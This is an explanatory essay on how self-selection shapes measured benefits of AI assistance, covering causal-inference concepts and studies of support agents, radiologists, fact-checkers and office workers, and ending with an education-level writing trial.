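# Who chooses to rely on AI assistance, and how that choice shapes its measured benefits and risks

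## Measuring the effect of a tool people choose to use

AI assistance is output that a person can use in a decision or a piece of work, such as a drafted reply to a customer, a suggested block of code, or a mark on a scan where a tumour may be. A person relies on the assistance when they use that output, whether or not they check it first. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose for themselves whether to open the tool and what to use it for, and most published figures on time saved or accidents avoided reflect those choices as well as the tool's effect.

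The people who would gain most from a tool need not be the people who use it. Trials that assign AI to workers often find the largest gains among weaker workers, while surveys find the heaviest use among workers who were already ahead. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, attributes this contrast to who adopts the tool and how they use it. Not all trials agree, though. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a university debating competition in which the abler participants gained more. The same tool can help weaker workers most and still be used most by stronger ones. Explaining how requires some care about what "the effect" of a tool means, since the term is used for several different quantities.

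### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians define the effect of a tool on a person as Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between two potential outcomes: Y(1) is what would happen if the person used the tool, and Y(0) is what would happen if the same person at the same moment did not. Only one of the two ever happens. For example, a support agent who answered a ticket with AI did not also answer it alone. As Cunningham explains in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a bigger dataset doesn't solve this problem, because one of the two outcomes is still missing for every person in it.

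Averages are easier to estimate. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in a group, so it compares everyone using the tool with nobody using it. The effect on users, which economists call the local average treatment effect, is the same mean over only the people who use the tool because somebody offered it to them. To measure the effect of the offer, or intention-to-treat effect, a researcher can offer the tool to a random half of a workforce and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other, whether or not they use it. A firm that wants to make a tool compulsory needs the average effect, while the effect of the offer is more relevant to a firm considering optional licences.

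### The gap between users and non-users

The cheapest comparison sets users against non-users. Yang (2026), in *Selection Bias and Randomized Controlled Trial*, splits that gap into two parts by adding and subtracting a quantity nobody observes, the outcome that users would have had without the tool:

**observed gap = effect on users + gap without the tool**

The left side is the average outcome of users minus the average outcome of non-users. The effect on users is the users' average Y(1) minus their own average Y(0). The gap without the tool is the users' average Y(0) minus the non-users' average Y(0), which is the difference the two groups would have had anyway. The formula follows from algebra and needs no assumptions, provided that "users" covers everyone who uses the tool. If nobody can get the tool without an offer, these are the same people who use it because of an offer. However,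 we can calculate only the left side from the data.

A hypothetical firm employs fifty novices and fifty experts. AI raises a novice's output from 10 units a day to 14 but lowers an expert's from 20 to 19, perhaps because checking the suggestions takes longer than writing without them. Half the staff would gain 4 units and half would lose 1, so the average effect is +1.5 units a day.

If the staff choose for themselves, and 80% of the experts and 20% of the novices use the tool, the users are forty experts and ten novices. They average 18 units, 6 more than the non-users, who average 12. But the users would have averaged 18 without AI too, because the forty experts lost one unit each and the ten novices gained four each, which cancel out. If instead 20% of the experts and 80% of the novices use the tool, the users average 3 units less than the non-users, even though the tool raises the users'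 average by 3 units.

| Invented firm, units per day | 80% of experts and 20% of novices use AI | 20% of experts and 80% of novices use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of users | 18 | 15 |
| Average output of non-users | 12 | 18 |
| Observed gap | +6 | −3 |
| Gap without the tool | +6 | −6 |
| Effect on users | 0 | +3 |
| Effect that non-users would have had | +3 | 0 |
| Average effect | +1.5 | +1.5 |

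The tool and the staff are identical in both columns, so the difference comes from two kinds of selection. Selection on levels means that users would have had different outcomes from non-users even without the tool, and the fourth row of the table gives its size. Selection on gains, sometimes called selection on slopes, means that people who would gain more from the tool are more likely, or less likely, to use it. The latter happens when mostly experts use the tool, because the people who would benefit are the ones who abstain. *Structural Models of Selection and Unobserved Heterogeneity* reserves "selection on levels" for cases where the choice is unrelated to the gain, whereas in the invented firm both kinds of selection happen at once.

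Whether a result for users applies to other people depends on whether people select on gains, that is, choose the tool based on how much they would gain from it. In *From LATE to MTE*, Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2015) show that the average effects on users, on non-users and on everyone are the same if nobody selects on gains, either because people don't know what they would gain or because they don't act on it. If people with larger gains are more likely to opt in, the effect on users overstates the average effect on everyone. For a change of policy, the paper defines a separate quantity, the effect per additional person the policy brings in. In the firm where experts dominate, the effect on current users is zero, but requiring everyone to use AI would bring in fifty people who gain 3 units on average.

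Even when people use a tool only if it helps them, comparing users with non-users can make the tool look harmful. Cunningham works through an extreme case, in which a doctor knows how long each of ten hypothetical COVID patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those it will help. Ventilation adds an average of 4.4 years to the lives of the patients who get it and would have shortened the others' lives by an average of 3.2 years. The ventilated patients still live an average of 0.4 years less than the rest, because they were much sicker to begin with.

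People who choose AI can misjudge how much it will help them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which participants chose whether to do simple tasks alone or with AI. They expected to save more time and effort than they did, and using AI produced no efficiency gain. They also used AI more often than people's predictions of their own use implied, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask about intentions. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the people who choose a tool gain more or less from it than those who don't, and the answer may well differ between tools.

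The same arithmetic explains how trials and surveys can give opposite results on inequality. AI has an equalising effect when weaker performers gain more from it than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. If everyone at the invented firm used AI, the gap between an expert and a novice would fall from 10 units to 5. When mostly experts choose to use it, the gap between the two groups' averages falls only to 8.4 units.

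### What a random offer measures

Random assignment removes the gap without the tool. A coin flip has no connection with skill or enthusiasm, so in a large enough group the two sides would have had about the same average outcome had nobody used AI. In a workplace, though, researchers can usually randomise only the offer, and some people with a licence never open the program. If nobody can use the tool without the offer, a second formula links what happens to the whole offered group with what happens to the users:

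**effect of the offer = take-up × effect on users**

Take-up is the share of people offered the tool who use it. If the invented firm made a random offer and mostly novices accepted, take-up would be 50% and the effect of the offer would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. This equals the average effect only because the non-users in this example would have gained nothing on average. If mostly experts accepted, the effect of the offer would be zero overall. Among novices alone it would be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and a reader who mistook this for the effect of using AI on a novice would underestimate that effect by a factor of five.

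Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up gives the tool's effect on users, under conditions set out in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). The offer must change how many people use the tool, which is easy to check. It must also be unrelated to people's potential outcomes and affect results only through use of the tool. Random assignment makes the offer unrelated to potential outcomes, but it doesn't stop the offer from affecting results in other ways. If licences come with a training day, or with a manager who starts paying attention, part of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI, but the division still counts all of it as the tool's effect on users. One person's offer must also not affect other people's results, a condition that fails if colleagues without a licence copy the AI-written replies of those who have one.

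Their remaining condition, monotonicity, rules out people who do the opposite of what the offer encourages. Without it, the measured effect of an offer can be zero or negative even when the tool helps everyone, because the gains of people who start using it are offset by the losses of people who stop. One of their examples is a social programme in which two officials screen applicants. Monotonicity requires the official who admits more people overall to admit everyone the stricter official would have admitted, which is unlikely when there are several criteria. Researchers can't use the data to test either monotonicity or the requirement that the offer work only through use, so they have to argue for both from knowledge of the setting.

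People without an offer can often use a public chatbot anyway, so take-up in the formula becomes the difference in AI use between the groups with and without an offer. Suppose 70% of workers with an offer use AI, as do 30% of workers without one. If the offer raises average output by 1.2 units, the implied effect of using AI is 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 units. This estimate applies only to people who use AI because of the offer, not to those who would use it regardless or those who refuse it either way.

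### Four choices behind a reported number

Besides who uses the tool, Imas includes in adoption such choices as which tasks people bring to AI and how they interact with it. These further choices can bias a measured effect even when everybody has the tool.

The same problem arises when one person chooses which tasks to use AI for. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs and ten five-hour jobs, and uses AI only on the short ones, where it saves no time. The jobs done with AI take four hours less on average, even though AI has no effect. The first formula still applies, with tasks in place of people. Task choice can also affect the result of a trial that offers the tool at random. If weaker workers bring AI problems on which its advice is poor, the trial can correctly measure a low benefit for them that would have been higher with different tasks.

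Even within one kind of task, people choose when to use a tool, and this can bias measurements of its effect. A doctor may consult AI only when a scan looks ambiguous, which makes the tool look worse than it is. A driver may switch assistance on only when the road is clear, which makes it look better. Sometimes the timing hides an effect completely. Cunningham describes a sailor who turns the rudder exactly enough to offset each gust, so that the boat goes straight and an onlooker concludes that the rudder does nothing. Safety statistics are especially vulnerable to this bias because an incident rate divides a count by an exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, and people's choice of when to use the tool determines which miles or conversations are counted.

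The fourth choice is whether to be measured at all, since workers can decline to join a trial or ignore a survey. People who dislike working without AI have a reason to avoid a study that might take it away. Randomisation makes the study's two groups comparable, but it doesn't correct for who stayed out, so a result that is accurate for the participants may not hold for the whole workforce.

### Why more data from the same users does not help

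Having millions of conversations in a company's logs does not solve these problems. Cunningham reruns the ventilator example with 100,000 simulated patients and a true average effect of 0.59 years. The measured gap is still only 0.24 years when the doctor picks the patients who will benefit, compared with 0.56, close to the true effect, when the doctor ignores who will benefit.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the exact size of the error when a sample average stands in for a population average:

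**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the thing being measured, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is how much that thing varies from person to person. The formula includes f but not the absolute number of records. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but self-selection does not, and even a small ρ can cause a large error. Using a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates ρ at about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, that produces an error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, about what a random sample of 400 people would give. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be a small fraction of one point.

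Researchers had a rare chance to check survey estimates of COVID vaccination against official counts. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of addresses, came much closer. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that ρ is a poor guide to whether a survey suits other purposes, such as tracking trends. A constant bias does cancel out of a trend, but the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

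Logs of AI use have the same weakness, and the user base shifts with every change in price or product. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that collecting more conversations from one platform makes the estimate for that platform more precise but doesn't change the population it describes. They can correct part of the problem by reweighting occupations to match their share of the workforce. It is harder to correct for which tasks people in each occupation bring to the chatbot, because there is no representative record of how workers divide their time among those tasks.

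## Customer support agents: gains by skill

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced AI in stages. Unlike chatbot logs, the employer's records covered the same people's work before and after they got the tool. Access to AI raised the problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and weaker agents gained 30% or more, while the most skilled gained little speed and lost a little quality.

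### The firm and the assistant

The agents answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Some worked for the company and others for outsourcing firms, and 89% were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent diagnosing the problem. Customers went to whichever agent was free, so strong agents did not get systematically harder cases.

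A software supplier built the assistant on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The supplier trained it further on past support chats, with data on whether the agent had solved the problem and how long the chat took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the assistant showed suggested replies and links to technical documents to the agent but not to the customer. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too little training data.

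Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before they got access, and the supplier had only two trainers, who both had other work. Managers decided who went when, and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting customer service. The company also capped the number of agents with access because the tool was expensive. As a result, colleagues in the same office got access at different times, and 3,517 agents never got it.

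Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these different dates to estimate the effect of access, by a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, they fit this equation to each agent's monthly results:

**problems solved per hour = agent's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × access**

Access is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before that, and β is the effect of access. If an agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour after getting AI, while similar agents without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months, β is 0.3. Permanent differences in skill don't bias the estimate, because the method compares each agent with their own past. The estimate is still wrong if the agents who got access would have improved faster than the others anyway.

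### Large gains at the bottom, little change at the top

Agents with access to the AI assistant solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% gain over the starting average of 1.97. Their chats got 3.7 minutes shorter, and they took on more chats per hour. On average, neither the share of problems solved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly. The 15% figure comes from about 2,160 of the 5,172 agents because the outsourcing firms did not record solved problems consistently.

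The researchers measured skill by ranking each agent against colleagues at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. Access to AI assistance raised the output of the lowest fifth by 0.5 problems an hour, or 36%. Output in the top fifth did not change significantly. These agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. Less experienced agents also gained more. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. A 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gains at 14% on average and 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

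### Did the best agents' habits spread?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the model learned the best agents' habits from their chats and passed them on to everyone else through its suggestions. Weak agents then get solutions they would not have thought of, while top agents get roughly what they would have written anyway.

If that is right, AI should help most where an agent lacks experience, and it does. Among topics equally common overall, AI shortened chats by 15% on those an agent had seen least and by 10% on those the agent had seen most.

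Agents who followed more of the AI's suggestions also tended to gain more. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. Those who followed the most in their first month with the tool gained close to 25%, while those who followed the least gained 10%. But agents chose how much to follow, so those who stood to gain more from the suggestions may have chosen to follow more of them.

Software outages are a better test of whether agents learned anything. During outages, which lasted from minutes to hours, agents with access got no suggestions, but they still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool. The gain grew with months of exposure, and it appeared among agents who had followed suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This looks like learning, although the estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The gain was also larger than the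 10% to 15% seen when the tool was working, and it is hard to see why losing the tool would speed agents up further. The researchers acknowledge that chats during outages may have differed from other chats.

The researchers' last piece of evidence is the agents' language. They turned each chat into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar these lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between strong and weak agents' chats was 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it, and the weak agents' writing had changed more. That fits the explanation, but people who copy from the same program will sound more alike whether or not its advice is good. The agents' English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines, which could please customers even if the agents were no better at diagnosing payroll problems.

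The spread of best practice is a plausible explanation of the equalising effect, and the results by topic support it fairly well. But the study cannot separate the gains from learning what the best agents do from the gains a language model could bring just by writing good English and finding the right document. Separating them would require a comparison with a version trained without the top performers' chats.

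### Selection inside the study

The agents whom managers picked to use AI were already more productive. They solved 2.0 problems an hour before they had AI and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never got it solved 1.7. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate the benefit, giving a gap of 0.8 problems an hour, well over twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for month and location still gives an estimate of 24%, which falls to 15% only after also adjusting for each agent's usual productivity and experience.

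Selection on gains is harder to rule out, since managers may have given the tool to the agents they expected to benefit. To check for this, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date when the first person in their team got access, which doesn't depend on which team-mates the manager chose. The estimate nearly doubled, to 0.55 problems an hour, or about 28%. So there is no sign that managers' choices inflated the result, though an estimate that changes this much between methods is not very precise.

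A small randomised pilot in August 2020 cannot settle the matter because the researchers know which 22 agents got the tool but not who was in the control group. Those 22 gained 0.20 problems an hour compared with all agents who did not yet have access.

Strong and weak agents with access followed suggestions at similar rates, so weaker agents' larger gains do not come from using the tool more. Agents who at first followed fewer than 20% of suggestions increased their use by more than half within five months, which the researchers took as a sign that sceptics came to value the tool. But top agents increased their use just as fast while gaining little or nothing, so rising use is weak evidence of benefit.

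Agents with AI access also had lower turnover. Among those with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving was about 10 percentage points below the 25% baseline. Selection may also explain part of this, if managers favoured people who seemed likely to stay. Turnover can hardly explain the main result, because output jumped in the first month of access and the method follows the same people over time. It matters more for the finding that agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as agents with over six months' experience and no AI, because that compares different people and the more experienced group includes only those who had not quit.

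Hiring had already narrowed the range of skill among these agents. Even the weakest fifth solved about 1.4 problems an hour, roughly 70% of the average. The researchers could not observe how skilled the companies' recruits were, let alone the applicants they rejected. The 36% is therefore the gain for the weakest people an employer was willing to hire. Rejected applicants might have gained more, or might have known too little to use the suggestions at all.

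### The losses among top agents

Some of the decline among top agents could be due to luck. An agent who ranks in the top fifth over three months has probably had a few easy customers, and would score a little worse afterwards with or without AI. Weak agents would improve a little for the same reason. Luck can't explain all of the results, because raw output rose among strong, middling and weak agents alike after they got access to the AI, but it could still exaggerate the difference between them. The results by experience are less vulnerable to this problem because time in the job does not depend on luck.

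If the losses are real, they are a little surprising, because top agents could have avoided them by ignoring bad suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that the agents may have sent adequate suggested replies instead of writing better ones. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay, so some agents may also have accepted slightly worse chats to handle more of them.

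These results don't show that AI made experts worse at their jobs, because the researchers did not test top agents separately during outages, when a loss of skill would appear. The results also provide little evidence about what experts could gain from a better tool. This one used a model from 2020 to imitate people like them, so they had little to learn from it.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

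In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a much larger experiment than the 2020 pilot. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and similar requests on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. For four weeks, 2,895 randomly chosen agents could see an AI-generated diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

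Offering agents the assistant cut the time they took to identify a problem by 8.2%. The offer raised use by only about 25 percentage points, so the implied reduction for agents who used the assistant is 32%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The agents therefore seem to have become quicker and more pleasant to deal with without solving more problems.

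Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table's last column shows how the ratings of agents with access changed from those four weeks to the next four.

| Agents by earlier rating | Share of chats in which they used AI | Estimated effect of the offer on ratings | Change in ratings, agents with access |
|---|---|---|---|
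| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | +0.80 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Third fifth | 22% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | −0.16 |

This result is a stronger version of the earlier pattern, but it probably overstates the differences. Customers rated only 15% of chats, so an agent's average depends partly on luck. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by the same ratings whose change they then measured, so low averages would tend to rise and high ones to fall even without AI. Comparing agents with and without the offer within each fifth would cancel out this tendency, but the regression they report adjusts only for daily changes common to all agents, and its estimates are close to the simple before-and-after changes. The results imply that using AI in every chat would lower the average rating of users in the top fifth by 1.5 points,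 from about 4.0 to 2.5. That is hard to believe of a tool that drafts a couple of lines. The calculation also divides by a very low take-up rate, which magnifies any bias more than fivefold.

Other measures give stronger evidence that the top agents did worse. The share of their customers who came back with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points, while the other four groups showed no significant change. The top agents also replied more slowly towards the end of a chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions, and spent more time away in other customers' chats. Ni and colleagues conclude that AI disrupted the way these agents handled several customers at once, though they call this evidence suggestive. Blind trust in AI is unlikely to explain the decline, since the top agents used it less than half as often as the weakest.

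In this trial, the people who stood to gain most also used the tool most, so offering it narrowed the gap between agents more than equal use would have. Surveys tend to find the opposite pattern of use. Imas points out that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool built into the agents' workflow, and Alibaba's tool was built in too. Agents who see suggestions in the chat window don't need the initiative to seek out a chatbot.

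Evidence from similar work is mixed. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 support agents, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Ni and colleagues cite it as further evidence that less experienced or less skilled workers gain more. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the support study with a sales trial in which AI screened the customers first. That left the harder cases to the human agents, and the skilled ones benefited more.

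## Laboratory tests of who gains and who loses

A weak support agent may gain from AI because they know less than a strong one, or because they are more willing to take advice. These explanations are hard to separate using workplace records, which don't show how good agents think they are. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured both ability and beliefs about ability in 732 people. People with lower ability gained more from AI, but among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more.

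### Guessing ages from photographs

The participants, US residents on an online research platform, looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Half the people in the photographs were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26, which made the task fairly hard. More accurate answers raised participants' chance of a $5 bonus, and they got no feedback during the task. For 493 randomly chosen participants, half the photographs came with an AI's estimate of the same probability. The other 239 never saw the AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants who saw its estimates knew that it was more accurate than the average person but not the best.

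Caplin and colleagues defined ability as the share of photographs on which a person's answer fell on the correct side of 50%. Confidence is the probability the person gives to the answer they lean towards, so an answer of 20% and an answer of 80% both count as 80% confidence. Calibration compares the two:

**calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|**

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Someone who is 80% confident on average but gets 65% right scores −15 points, as does someone who is 65% confident and gets 80% right. The researchers measured both traits on photographs that people judged without AI, and measured the benefit of AI on different photographs. Lucky guesses therefore couldn't make someone seem both more skilled and less helped by AI, as a run of easy customers could in the Alibaba trial.

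AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. At equal calibration, people one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.) At equal ability, people one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more. Less able people with accurate beliefs about themselves gained nearly 10 points, while the same estimates imply that able people with inaccurate beliefs gained only about 3.

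More able people gain less because their own answers are more often as good as the AI's. Calibration matters because each person has to decide how far to move towards the AI's answer. Overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people on those where it was wrong. Nearly 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. Even when they could see the AI's estimate, 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied it every time.

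Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI. It should have if it merely reflected ability that the 80-photograph test missed. A statistical correction for measurement error made the estimated effect of calibration larger but less precise.

AI narrowed the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker participants in this experiment, and Caplin and colleagues estimated that better calibration would have narrowed it further. Without AI, the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of accuracy was 5.8 points. AI reduced it to 3.9 points, or by 34%. If everyone had been perfectly calibrated, the estimated gap with AI would have been 2.3 points, 61% smaller than without AI. The weakest participants had the most to gain from AI, but they were also among the worst calibrated, which kept them from getting the full benefit. Better calibration without AI would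 have left the gap almost unchanged, because knowing how well you guess ages doesn't improve your guesses.

The 61% is a projection, and I put much less weight on it than on the 34%. It extends a straight-line relationship to a level of calibration far from that of most participants. It also assumes that people whose calibration improves would behave like people who were well calibrated to begin with. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour, but they did not test whether trained people benefit more from AI.

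### A good prediction that did not help radiologists

Experts might weigh advice better than online volunteers do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment randomly varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so there is no sign that the study attracted unusually weak or careless readers.

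The AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer per patient. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%. Because there were no definitive tests, the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Several other ways of constructing this benchmark gave similar results.

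The average effect of roughly zero combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was there. More information cannot make people do worse on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly.

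Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a standard model of how people revise beliefs. The model uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and takes their logarithm so that separate pieces of evidence can simply add up:

**log-odds with AI = d × own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI**

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfect reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own judgement (d). The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement, with estimates of b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

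Giving a good prediction too little weight wastes some of its value, but can't by itself make a reader worse off. If the only error is a low b, the reader adjusts in the right direction, but too little. If that adjustment changes a decision, a perfect reader would have made the same change.

The harm comes from treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI gives 40%. That is four times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate. But suppose that on X-rays with this kind of shadow, the AI typically gives 60% when the disease is present and 40% when it is absent. Its 40% is then evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should have gone below 20%. A low b makes the mistaken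 increase smaller but doesn't turn it into a decrease.

The data fit this account fairly well. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw them tended to raise their estimates, although using the information correctly would have lowered them. The researchers also grouped readings by whether the theory predicted that AI would help or harm. Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.095 in the quarter of readings where a benefit was clearly expected. It rose by 0.042 in the 22% where harm was expected, and by 0.032 in the rest, where the theory made no clear prediction. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

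The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether radiologists reason badly about probabilities or have a wrong idea of how the AI works. Participants studied 50 example predictions beforehand but got no feedback on their own cases, so the experiment can't show whether they would learn to use the tool better. The result is for probabilities alone, from a 2019 model, and may not apply to newer tools that mark a suspicious area or explain a finding.

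Newer experiments still find that wrong advice misleads experts. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms. On cases the AI had missed, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) than those using AI. The AI had got nearly half the mammograms in the test wrong, so this result shows the harm from a mistake rather than the net effect of using AI in a clinic.

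### Which radiologists gained?

About 48% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better with AI on average. In a 2024 analysis described in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*, Yu and colleagues used data from 140 of the participants to look for ways to predict who would benefit. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained.

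Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the gain either. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's unassisted error and their improvement, each extra point of error appeared to add about 0.36 points of improvement. Luck can produce this pattern, as it can among support agents ranked by their past results. Measuring skill and improvement on separate sets of cases removed most of the relationship, and the rest was not statistically significant. The same correction might well shrink some of the differences in gains by skill that other studies report.

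The model of belief revision may explain why experience predicts so little, though nobody has tested this directly. Experience may make a radiologist's own reading more accurate, but it doesn't teach them how far an unfamiliar program's errors overlap with their own, and the gain depends on both.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) applied the method of the age-guessing experiment to 68 of the radiologists and found that lower ability and better calibration both predicted larger gains from AI. The calibration result adds to the work of Yu and colleagues, who did not examine whether radiologists knew how accurate they were. The two analyses disagree about ability, and because both use data from the same experiment, resolving the disagreement would require a new group of radiologists.

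Expertise may matter more when AI gives reasons as well as probabilities. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a South Korean study in which a language model gave readers diagnostic suggestions with explanations. The researchers thought expertise might protect readers from explanations that were persuasive but wrong. The study had only 10 readers, so this is a hypothesis worth testing on a larger group.

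### Designing the assistance around people's mistakes

If people use AI advice badly, a designer can change which cases they see and what the AI tells them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and could also search the web.

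The method depends on V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI assigns a probability x that the statement is true. Simply following the AI gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that exceeds V(x), the designer should let the AI decide alone. It did so when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. Between those values, people were more accurate than the AI alone. When the AI gave 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

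The researchers used V(x) to predict the accuracy of different arrangements, then tested five of them on new participants. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured result.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
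| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 6 points, to almost exactly that of the AI alone. Splitting the cases between people and the AI was slightly more accurate. Once the AI had taken the cases where it was confident, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in the second stage. The chest X-ray experiment led to a similar recommendation, that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

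Participants erred mostly by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, this overconfidence accounts for nearly all of the under-use of AI, and distrust of the AI accounts for very little. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% probability, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

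Splitting the work helps less as AI improves. The researchers combined their estimate of V(x) with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than the AI alone. This calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

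### An office task across education levels

In these judgement tasks the AI supplied a number, but generative AI can do most of the work itself, which may change who benefits. In an early experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks, with or without ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, access raised the quality of their writing by 0.45 SD and reduced the time they took by 0.83 SD, and weaker writers gained more.

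Everyone in that experiment had been to college. The 2026 trial compared people with different amounts of education, which studies inside one firm can rarely do because employers have already selected their staff. It involved 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had completed less than half of a post-secondary program, if any. Participants read a business report and replied to an email from a fictional boss. Their replies had to explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution. A random half had access to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and preloaded with the report, and 84% of them chose to use it. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

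| Average score, in SDs above the less educated group without AI | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email task, no access to AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Email task, access to AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
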